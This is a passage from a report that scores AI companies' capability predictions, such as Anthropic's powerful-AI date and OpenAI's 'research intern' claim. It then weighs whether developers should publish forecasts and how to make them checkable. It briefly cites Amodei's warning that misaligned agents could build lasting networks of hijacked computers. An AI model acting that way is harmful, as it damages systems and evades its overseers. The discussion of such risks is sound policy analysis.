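| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |
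| OpenAI: AI capable of very small discoveries | November 2025 | 2026 | Greatly exceeded |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: models close to helping non-experts make bioweapons | 2025 | No date | Both added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution |
| Google: Gemini could reach a critical level in cyber security | 2025 | "Next few months" | Not reached by November 2025 |

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

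In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, and wrote in a blog post about them that it expected powerful AI to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

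Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025) found that Anthropic had stated the prediction more firmly in some places than in others. Anthropic's blog post credited the expectation to an earlier essay by Amodei, but that essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The formal recommendations also used "could". Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI this soon, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, so the official date may not reflect what most of the staff believed.

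Anthropic gave no probability for its prediction of when powerful AI would arrive. Greenblatt assumed that it meant about 50%, and put his own probability at 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, that outcome will have been about 1.9 times as likely under his forecast as under a 50% forecast (0.94/0.50). If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio is only 1.25, so a miss would be only weak evidence against its forecast. If powerful AI does arrive by then, that outcome will have been about 8 times as likely under a 50% forecast as under Greenblatt's.

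To make the prediction testable, Greenblatt listed three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. The first should be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies.

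He also worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic was right. He took the schedule in *AI 2027*, moved the arrival of powerful AI earlier, to March 2027, and shortened the steps before it to about 60% of their original length.

| Date | Engineering tasks inside the company that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 |
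| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Not applicable |

Progress has fallen well short of this schedule. Greenblatt guessed that time horizons on a company's internal tasks are about half as long as on METR's tests, and later put the ratio at between a third and a half. METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 therefore corresponds to 9 to 13.5 hours on internal tasks, slightly past the March milestone. OpenAI's success rates imply a shorter horizon of about two hours in October.

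Greenblatt had expected December 2026 to resemble the March milestone, so he was roughly right about internal tasks. He was too cautious about METR's tests. The trend he relied on put the 50% horizon at 16 hours and the 80% horizon at 3 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had measured both for Claude Mythos Preview by May.

Greenblatt's largest error concerned big software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but in April Redwood Research published his revised estimate of around 20 times. He had expected Anthropic to reach projects such as rewriting a compiler from scratch in October or November 2026, but by April Claude had already written a C compiler almost entirely on its own. He nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to just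 under 30%, which still makes full automation by early 2027 unlikely.

The speed-up milestones are harder to judge because the estimates disagree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions an April survey of Anthropic staff with an average estimated speed-up of 4x. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated 2x for coding, and a private estimate by Greenblatt was 1.7x for all AI research labour. Depending on the estimate, AI either passed the June milestone early or had not yet reached the March one.

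Amodei doesn't claim that powerful AI has arrived. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that today's models can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's agents have proved previously unsolved theorems, which is one part of his definition of powerful AI. But METR found that people still control the research at Anthropic, The Indian Express reports.

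Anthropic's later statements are less definite than its 2025 prediction. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further off. The Blaze's *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026) quotes the company's October share prospectus, which presents a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's summary of powerful AI, as a hope rather than a forecast. A commenter on the forum copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had suspected that the early-2027 date was an outdated company position that Anthropic would either update or quietly drop.

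In mid-2026 Anthropic published a prediction that is easier to check. It wrote that if the trend in time horizons continued, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within AI's reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. The first part was cautious, because Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. The second part is on track, since at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about May 2027.

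### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first claim has a number and a deadline, but he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

| Whose code | Evidence | Was it 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Estimates far below 90% | No |
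| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Leaders' estimates of 90% or more | Possibly, but Anthropic published no measurement |

When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the prediction would have failed even if the true figures were twice its estimates. That October, Amodei maintained that the prediction was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

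Claude's share of Anthropic's code depends on which lines are counted. Before Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic calls that figure conservative, partly because the total includes code that other programs generated automatically. For example, if other programs generated 10 of every 100 merged lines and Claude wrote 81 of the other 90, its share would be 81% of all the lines but 90% of those written by either Claude or a person.

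The first official figure above 90% is for September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline. It comes from the prospectus, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company didn't define a "contribution" to its code, which could mean a line, a single change or a set of changes. Anthropic also warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating figures.

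The eightfold rise in merged code was for the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported in the same prospectus that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the company changed what it was counting, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Figures from other companies are also hard to compare, because some companies count new code and others count shipped code or work that AI only assisted. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists 75% at Google, about 60% at Airbnb and about 35% at the streaming company Fubo. The evidence supports the more modest claim in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies.

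The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity, as is the amount of code. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40% in autumn 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman would rather define such a researcher than look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

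These were goals, and a company can sensibly pursue a goal it expects to miss. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman's warning that "we may totally fail". Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI planned around the dates but might be quite wrong about them. The Information nevertheless described them as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI. Neither man gave a probability, so outsiders can't tell how far the goals were also forecasts.

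On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

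The definition is easy to satisfy because it sets no success rate. In October, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI's claim is plausible if "can carry out" means "sometimes succeeds, with help", but it would have failed a requirement of 80% success without help. Much of OpenAI's other evidence measures the amount of work, such as 3.1 days of agent effort for each day of human labour in mid-August, and is little guide to the quality of the research.

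OpenAI reports strong progress toward the 2028 goal but has published no test for it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the goal, an AI researcher, as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, so the published data show the least progress there.

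### OpenAI's expectation of small discoveries

OpenAI made its most cautious prediction in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It expected AI in 2026 to be "capable of making very small discoveries", and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months after publication, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The prediction came true if read literally, since a system that can solve a famous problem can presumably also make small discoveries. But anyone who used it to prepare for 2026 would have expected far too little. OpenAI didn't define "very small" or "more significant", and it gave a date by which it was confident of larger discoveries but no earliest date. The Navier–Stokes result therefore doesn't strictly contradict the second part, although it came more than a year before 2028.

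### Warnings about dangerous abilities

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts create bioweapons, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Google warned that year that Gemini could reach a critical capability level for cyber security in the "next few months". At that level, a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards.

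Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released the Claude 4 family, which Contrary Research records as the first to require the company's Level 3 safety classification. OpenAI applied its "high" rating for biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its models had crossed the threshold, but both acted as a precaution because they couldn't rule it out. The warnings therefore predicted the companies' actions well, but it is harder to judge how well they predicted the models' capabilities.

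Google's warning had a rough deadline, and by Google's own assessment Gemini 3 Pro still had not reached the level when it was released in November 2025. Google had said only that Gemini "could" reach it, so the warning was not strictly wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cyber security risk, as Kahn reports. OpenAI had seen preliminary evidence that the model was at this level on 7 August, about a month before the public learned of it.

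In September 2026, Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If no such attack happens by September 2027, he may have been wrong about the agents' abilities, or developers may have improved their safeguards in response. Only tests of what the agents can do would show which explanation is right.

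### Motives to overstate and understate

Developers can profit from predicting rapid progress. Infobae repeats the observation that Anthropic's 90% figure also advertises Claude Code. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes Anthropic telling investors that using Claude to build new versions of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

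Admitting to a dangerous ability can hurt a developer. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of its possible cyber abilities, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% within a week. OpenAI moved most of that computing power to other models, so it lost less than the figure suggests, but the loss fell on the model it was about to release.

The same ability can be both a selling point and a danger. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that METR thought understated the acceleration of the company's research. In October, Anthropic promoted that acceleration to investors in its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Thezvi reads the prospectus as presenting AI building AI as the core of the business plan while greatly playing down the danger.

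Warnings can also serve a company's interests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for the leading developers would protect them from competition, according to Freedom Bunker. None of these motives proves that a particular prediction was insincere. They also don't all bias forecasts in the same direction, so lowering every forecast wouldn't correct for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing dates, since a company that keeps its forecasts private never has to explain a miss. Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. OpenAI also reported on its intern goal in the month of the deadline. Anthropic set no date for reviewing its prediction of powerful AI. Redwood Research asks proponents of that prediction to acknowledge the error if it turns out to be wrong.

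## Should developers publish their capability predictions?

Developers should probably publish what they expect their next models to be able to do, but share details that would help competitors only with governments or trusted evaluators. The main benefit would be time to prepare for new capabilities, though companies might adjust their predictions to suit themselves, which is the main danger. Few of the arguments on either side rest on direct evidence, because developers have published few predictions that anyone could score.

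### Time to prepare

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include assessing a model's risks before and during training where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they could disclose before a large training run, including the expected capability level and whether the model will approach any of the company's risk thresholds. Governments used to learn about powerful new models from company announcements, and Belfield argues that this may lead them to respond late and then overreact. With earlier notice, evaluators could reserve staff, security agencies could prepare defences, and schools and job centres could plan ahead.

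Suppose a developer trains a model for three months and then uses it internally for six weeks before release. A prediction published at the start of training would give outsiders four and a half months' notice before release, compared with six weeks for an announcement made when staff first test the finished model. The public learned of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities about a month after OpenAI first saw evidence of them. Peter Wildeford told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about new abilities closer to when developers notice them. An accurate forecast could give even more warning.

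A warning can be useful even if the danger is unlikely, but it needs a probability. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when

p > C/L

where p is the chance that the loss would otherwise occur. For a company that could spend $10 million to prevent $200 million in losses from hacking, the threshold is 5%. Google's 2025 warning that Gemini "could" soon reach a critical level in cyber security was compatible with a probability of 2% or of 60%, so such a company could not have used it to decide.

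There is little evidence about how well governments and companies would use the extra time. A month is enough to fix some software flaws but not to retrain a workforce.

### Checking safeguards against expected abilities

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers try to forecast the capabilities of future models and avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle. If a company keeps its forecast private, outsiders can't tell whether it is following this advice.

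A published prediction can help outsiders check whether a company is preparing for what it expects. Because Anthropic had published its prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses companies' safety work, could point out to Transformer that the company had no plan for reaching the security such AI would require by then. The criticism holds whether or not the date proves right, since a company that expects powerful AI by a given date should have a plan for securing it by then.

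A developer that uses tests of its current model to justify training a stronger one is assuming that it can forecast how the two will differ. A regulator could require the developer to state and justify that assumption, and could halt the training if the justification was inadequate. Regulators currently have little to examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. A numerical forecast with a date could be checked.

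Belfield also suggests a consistency check. Scaling laws relate a model's expected ability to its computing power, training time and dataset size, so a government that knew all four could see whether they fit together. If a company planned to use ten times as much compute but predicted no new abilities, officials could ask why. The check is only rough, because models with almost the same pretraining loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can differ greatly in ability, so a mismatch would not prove that a company had been dishonest.

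### A record of what a developer understands

A developer that repeatedly predicts its models' abilities well probably understands them better than one that doesn't. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for GovAI, turns this idea into a formal test:

1. The developer gives a regulator a finished model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator designs new tests of the same kinds of task and describes them to the developer, but prevents it from running them.
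3. The developer predicts whether the model will pass each one.
4. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

If the developer's predictions are little better than a coin toss, it doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations, so its assurances about how the model will behave in public use deserve less trust. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. To set a fair standard, Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute.

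The same reasoning applies to predictions made before training. OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4 are good evidence that its researchers understood how scores on short programming problems would improve, but their later surprise when models began to solve open problems in mathematics is evidence that this understanding had limits.

Chan is unsure whether the formal test would be worth the trouble. A regulator might learn more by running additional tests. If everyone predicts badly, the results won't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, although it would be useful to know that nobody can predict these models.

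### Making surprises visible

Without an earlier forecast, people can easily convince themselves that they expected whatever happened. We can tell that the roughly twofold speed-up METR reported at Anthropic was a surprise because Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller one. According to thezvi, the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. This is good evidence that information from inside a company can change outsiders' expectations, though METR mostly disclosed results rather than predictions.

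A developer could also promise to stop and investigate if a model exceeds its forecasts. Suppose it publishes ranges for 20 test scores, each with a 90% chance of containing the result. Even a well-calibrated developer should expect two misses, so a single miss is no reason for alarm. If the errors were independent, five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time. In practice, one unexpected advance, such as reasoning training, can push many scores above their ranges at once. Five misses might then share a single cause, but the developer would have failed to foresee it and would need to understand it before going further.

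### The main proposals

Few of the main proposals would require developers to publish predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball would have companies announce major abilities they have already observed, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) would base regulation on forecasts, but developers would not make them. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* describes a voluntary pilot for the most compute-intensive or most general models.

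| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Who would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Expected capability level before training, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | The public or governments, depending on how sensitive it is |
| Kokotajlo and Ball | Major new abilities, when the developer first observes them | The public |
| Chan | How well the developer can predict new test results | A regulator |
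| Abaluck | The probability of specified disasters | A regulator |
| GovAI | Capability test results and compute use, before and during training | The UK government |

Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about whether California should have adopted the AI safety bill SB 1047, so their agreement on transparency is some evidence that it appeals to people on both sides of that debate. Under their plan, a company would reveal what its model could do but not how it achieved this. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. An anonymous announcement would still warn the public, but it would prevent outsiders from building a record of each company's honesty. Outsiders might also soon work out which company it was, since Kokotajlo and Ball name only four leading companies.

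They also want companies to publish safety cases, which are explanations of why a model will not cause a catastrophe. These would cover internal models, and companies could redact sensitive parts. Regulators would not have to approve the documents, but outside scientists could criticise them.

In Abaluck's scheme, a public agency would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a developer continued as planned. If the combined risk passed a set limit, the developer would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

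The scheme depends on forecasting ability that AI has yet to demonstrate. Abaluck finds that the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. Inside information might close that gap, and he proposes testing this first on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. How much risk is acceptable is also unsettled. Abaluck considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly unacceptable but leaves lower thresholds for separate study.

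One developer proposal, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, would base requirements on companies' safety frameworks and system cards. A system card describes a model that already exists, so it comes too late to give the kind of warning Belfield wants.

### Help to competitors

Belfield accepts that competitors could learn about a company's performance and costs from its expected capability level. The risk is greater if the company also publishes its compute, because competitors can then compare compute with capability, just as a regulator would. For example, if most developers would need 10^27 FLOP to reach a certain score, and one company expects to reach it with 2 × 10^26, competitors learn that its methods are about five times as efficient.

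A company can avoid most of this by publishing the ability it expects and giving the compute figure and exact dates to a government. It can also publish a range, such as an 80% chance that the next model's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks will be between 30 and 80 hours. The range reveals roughly how strong the model should be but nothing about how the company will train it.

Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show how much a company may want to withhold, but its newer agreement with METR is less restrictive. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can remove. The examples do not include predicted test scores.

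A company that published alone could still lose business to less open competitors, so it would be fairer if all the leading developers published at once. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, similarly favors policies that don't put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and that have few downsides even if the feared risks never appear.

According to Belfield, compliance should take little extra work because companies already make such predictions when they plan a training run. Cotra's experience suggests that legal and public relations reviews may take more effort than the forecasts. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she describes how lawyers and communications staff at companies reviewed the companies' answers to METR's questions for a risk report. For months afterwards, while companies decided what to redact, only a small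 group within METR could see and discuss all the answers. A short list of numbers should need less review than a long questionnaire, but companies would probably still check every number.

Competition law should not be a serious obstacle to publishing predictions. Belfield expects concerns to arise when competitors exchange sensitive information privately, but not when a company shares it with the public or a government. Cotra finds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult.

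### Encouraging a race

A prediction of rapid progress could make competitors hurry and persuade investors to pay for more computing power. There is some evidence of the effect on investors. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia used METR's time horizon trend to argue that agent performance was the exponential curve to bet on. It is unclear how much money investors then spent, or whether they would have spent it anyway.

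Predictions can also become targets. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing, and chip companies later treated it as a pace they had to match. Published AI forecasts might have the same effect, especially if the press treated a missed forecast as a failure.

But companies already promote rapid progress to investors, as Anthropic did in its share prospectus. A careful forecast with a range might add little to the excitement, and could reduce it if rivals had expected more. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

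A more radical reply is to share much more. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes giving competitors access to a company's internal models, so that no company could easily stay ahead and all would have less to gain from racing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would go further, letting everyone see almost everything any AI researcher can see, except the models themselves and some private data. Cotra likes the idea but concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

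These plans don't fully answer the objection to publishing predictions, because a prediction reveals that a company is ahead without helping others catch up. Publishing predictions could therefore encourage racing even if complete openness would discourage it.

### Predictions used as marketing

If companies can choose when to publish and what to predict, they will tend to publish the predictions that make them look good. A bold prediction attracts attention immediately, and if it turns out to be wrong, the embarrassment comes later, if at all. Outsiders can limit this selectivity by asking every company the same questions on the same schedule and comparing the answers with the results.

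Release dates would be a poor basis for that schedule. *Attaching requirements to model releases* warns that companies already hurry before a release, so staff would rush any extra work that could delay it. Most of the risk probably comes from internal use, which has usually begun before release. A deadline before training starts, or on a fixed date each quarter, would avoid both problems.

### Low forecasts and unwelcome results

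If a high forecast brings new obligations, developers have a reason to forecast low. Suppose a developer must add expensive safeguards for any dangerous ability it thinks has at least a 20% chance of appearing. It privately gives each of 20 abilities a 30% chance but reports 19%. If its private estimates are right, about six of the abilities will appear, compared with about four if the reported figures are right. But even if 19% were an honest and accurate estimate for each ability and the outcomes were independent, six or more would appear about one time in six. Twenty results would therefore not be enough to prove that the developer had lowered its numbers.

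Chan points out that punishing underestimates more heavily than overestimates would lead developers to exaggerate instead. He suggests that regulators also grade the reasoning behind each forecast and penalise developers that repeatedly overestimate. Regulators could also base obligations on outside tests and forecasts, so that developers could not escape them just by forecasting low. Abaluck's scheme does this, but it gives companies a reason to withhold information from the forecasting models. To deter this, he proposes audits, fines and, in serious cases, the loss of permission to train or release leading models.

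A duty to report bad news can also discourage companies from looking for it. Kokotajlo and Ball's plan carries this risk because a company has to report a new ability only after observing it. Requiring an answer for every item on a fixed list would make it harder for a company to hide what it hasn't checked, though it could still put little work into its answers. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Kokotajlo and Ball also recommend, would help if staff knew that the public forecast differed from the private one.

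The evidence on whether companies hide unwelcome results is mixed. Developers published higher hacking scores in 2025 than respondents to AI Digest's survey had expected, but according to METR, Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 understated how much its research had accelerated.

### False confidence in weak methods

Governments might trust a forecast too much because it comes from the company building the model. OpenAI's expectation of "very small discoveries" in 2026 would have been safer to rely on if it had come with a range wide enough to include results like the Navier–Stokes solution.

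Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, addresses a similar problem with companies' safety commitments. Careful research into the risks could take decades, so he recommends that companies publish rough commitments early and improve them. He thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions.

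This approach would suit predictions if companies kept every earlier version public. A company can make a vague commitment more precise over time, but if it rewrites a vague prediction after seeing the result, it can make the prediction look correct.

### Limited and delayed disclosure

Most replies to these objections involve sharing predictions with fewer people or sharing them later. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, treats who gets access and how soon as separate decisions. Each choice keeps some of the benefits of publication and loses others.

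| Form of disclosure | Time to prepare | Public record of accuracy | Help to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction published before training | Months, for everyone | Yes | Some |
| Prediction given only to a government or evaluator before training | Months, for the recipient and anyone it warns | No | Little, unless it leaks |
| The same, then published when the model is released | Months, for the recipient and anyone it warns | Yes | Little |
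| Announcement when an ability first appears | Weeks, for everyone | No, because there was no prediction | Some |

Delayed publication is a good compromise for sensitive details, because most of them lose value to competitors once the model is on sale. It works only if someone who receives the details before publication is willing and able to warn others in time. For dangerous abilities, a company could publish the probability that the model will have them before training starts, and keep the supporting evidence confidential until release.

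### Abilities the developer cannot foresee

A developer can reveal only what it knows. When OpenAI published its loss record, Jakub Pachocki named the level of loss at which he expects important but still unknown abilities to appear. Governments can tell from this roughly when to be careful, but a hospital or a software company can't tell what to prepare for.

An admission of ignorance can still justify caution if the developer explains how it will watch for surprises. Belfield expects some surprises however good the forecasts are, and would have companies describe before training how they will monitor a model's abilities as it develops. Kokotajlo and Ball propose that developers announce new abilities soon after their staff discover them, which is the earliest warning a developer can give of an ability nobody thought to predict.

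## How should a prediction be written and scored so that it can be checked?

Outsiders can check a prediction if the forecaster settles in advance which model it is about, which test will measure the model and who will judge the result. The forecaster should also give a probability or a range, so that outsiders can score many predictions together and see how far to trust the next one. Some scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they work less well for AI developers than for weather forecasters, because tests of AI are often too imprecise to show whether a prediction was right and a developer can influence the result it predicts.

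### The parts of a checkable prediction

| Part | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model or date | A named developer's next model, or the best model by a date, and whether internal models count | An ability that appears on time in an internal model looks late |
| Test and version | The exact tasks and scoring program | A new version of OSWorld moved one model's score from 28% to 36% |
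| Elicitation and budget | Tools, number of attempts and spending per task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% or 62% on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the scaffold |
| Probability or range | A number | "Could" is compatible with both 2% and 60% |
| Resolution criteria | What counts as a yes, and what happens if the test changes or disappears | OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, so a survey question about it had no answer |
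| Resolver | A named person or organisation outside the developer | OpenAI defined, measured and graded its own "research intern" |
| Revisions | A dated record of every version | A forecaster can quietly replace a bad prediction |

Even careful question writers can overlook details that affect the score. The AI Digest survey asked for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI explains that the answer, 1.13, came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The maximum score also varies by task, from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but for five it could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, probably because they hadn't considered that there was a limit.

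The survey's organisers also updated the starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents seem to have reasoned from the lower figure. A question should therefore state the current best score, its date and the highest possible score.

### Rewriting a vague claim

In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that in 2027 AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person weeks. That is more specific than most developers' predictions, but it leaves out how often a model has to succeed and at what kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that these details can change time horizons about 20-fold. Here is one way to make the claim checkable, with invented numbers.

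| Part | Rewritten prediction |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Anthropic's most capable model, released or internal, that finishes training by 30 September 2027 |
| Test and version | METR's longer software tasks with checkable answers, as METR used them in November 2026 |
| Elicitation and budget | A scaffold that METR chooses, with up to $1,000 of model use per attempt |
| Probability | 70% that the 50% time horizon is at least 80 hours, or two working weeks |
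| Range | 80% chance that the horizon is between 50 and 300 hours |
| Resolution criteria | METR's first central estimate decides, if METR publishes it by 31 December 2027. If METR can report only a lower bound, a bound of 80 hours or more counts as a yes, and nobody scores the range. If Anthropic refuses access, it gets the worst possible score |
| Resolver | METR measures the horizon, and a named outside referee settles disputes |
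| Revisions | The original stays public, and every change has a date and a reason |

The prediction includes the rule about lower bounds because models may be too capable for these tasks to measure by the deadline. Without the rule, fast progress could make the prediction impossible to resolve.

Strict wording can also make a question measure the wrong thing. For example, some LEAP panellists' forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems partly reflected the prize's waiting period. It helps to ask someone other than the question's writer to look for ways the answer could be "no" even though the model has the ability.

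### Recording revisions

Forecasters should change their predictions when they learn something new, but readers need to see what changed and why. *We need Git for AI Timelines*, a forum post, suggests that forecasters keep their predictions in a shared file and record each change with a date and a reason, as programmers do with code. Its main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in early 2026 moved his predicted date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the post, about half of that 18-month shift came from one changed assumption, that the milestone requires a time horizon of one year instead of three. The post criticizes him for giving only one reason, that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

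A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team could update its website more often than once a quarter, but was wary of committing to extra work. A short note with each change would probably be enough. It should distinguish changes based on new evidence about AI from changes to the definition of the milestone, because a forecaster who only changes the definition hasn't learned anything about how fast AI is progressing.

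### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are better. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

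| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for three rises in OpenAI's risk levels were 60%, 65% and 30%. All three rises happened, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.258 and an average logarithmic score of 0.72. Both are slightly worse than the scores for answering 50% every time, because both rules penalise the 30% forecast heavily.

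The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank forecasters differently. If nine out of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 99% every time gets a Brier score of 0.098, slightly better than the 0.100 of someone who said 80% every time. On the logarithmic score, the more confident forecaster does clearly worse, at 0.47 against 0.36, because of the one confident miss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data, so the scorer has to choose a rule based on how the scores will be used. The logarithmic score has an advantage for dangerous abilities, because a developer that calls an ability practically impossible gets a very bad score if it appears.

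The scorer also has to decide which version of a revised forecast counts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance for the first 300 days of a year and 95% for the last 65, and the event happens. The final version has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, but the average score over the year is 0.40. For warnings about a new model, the version published before training matters most.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

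A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always worsens their expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

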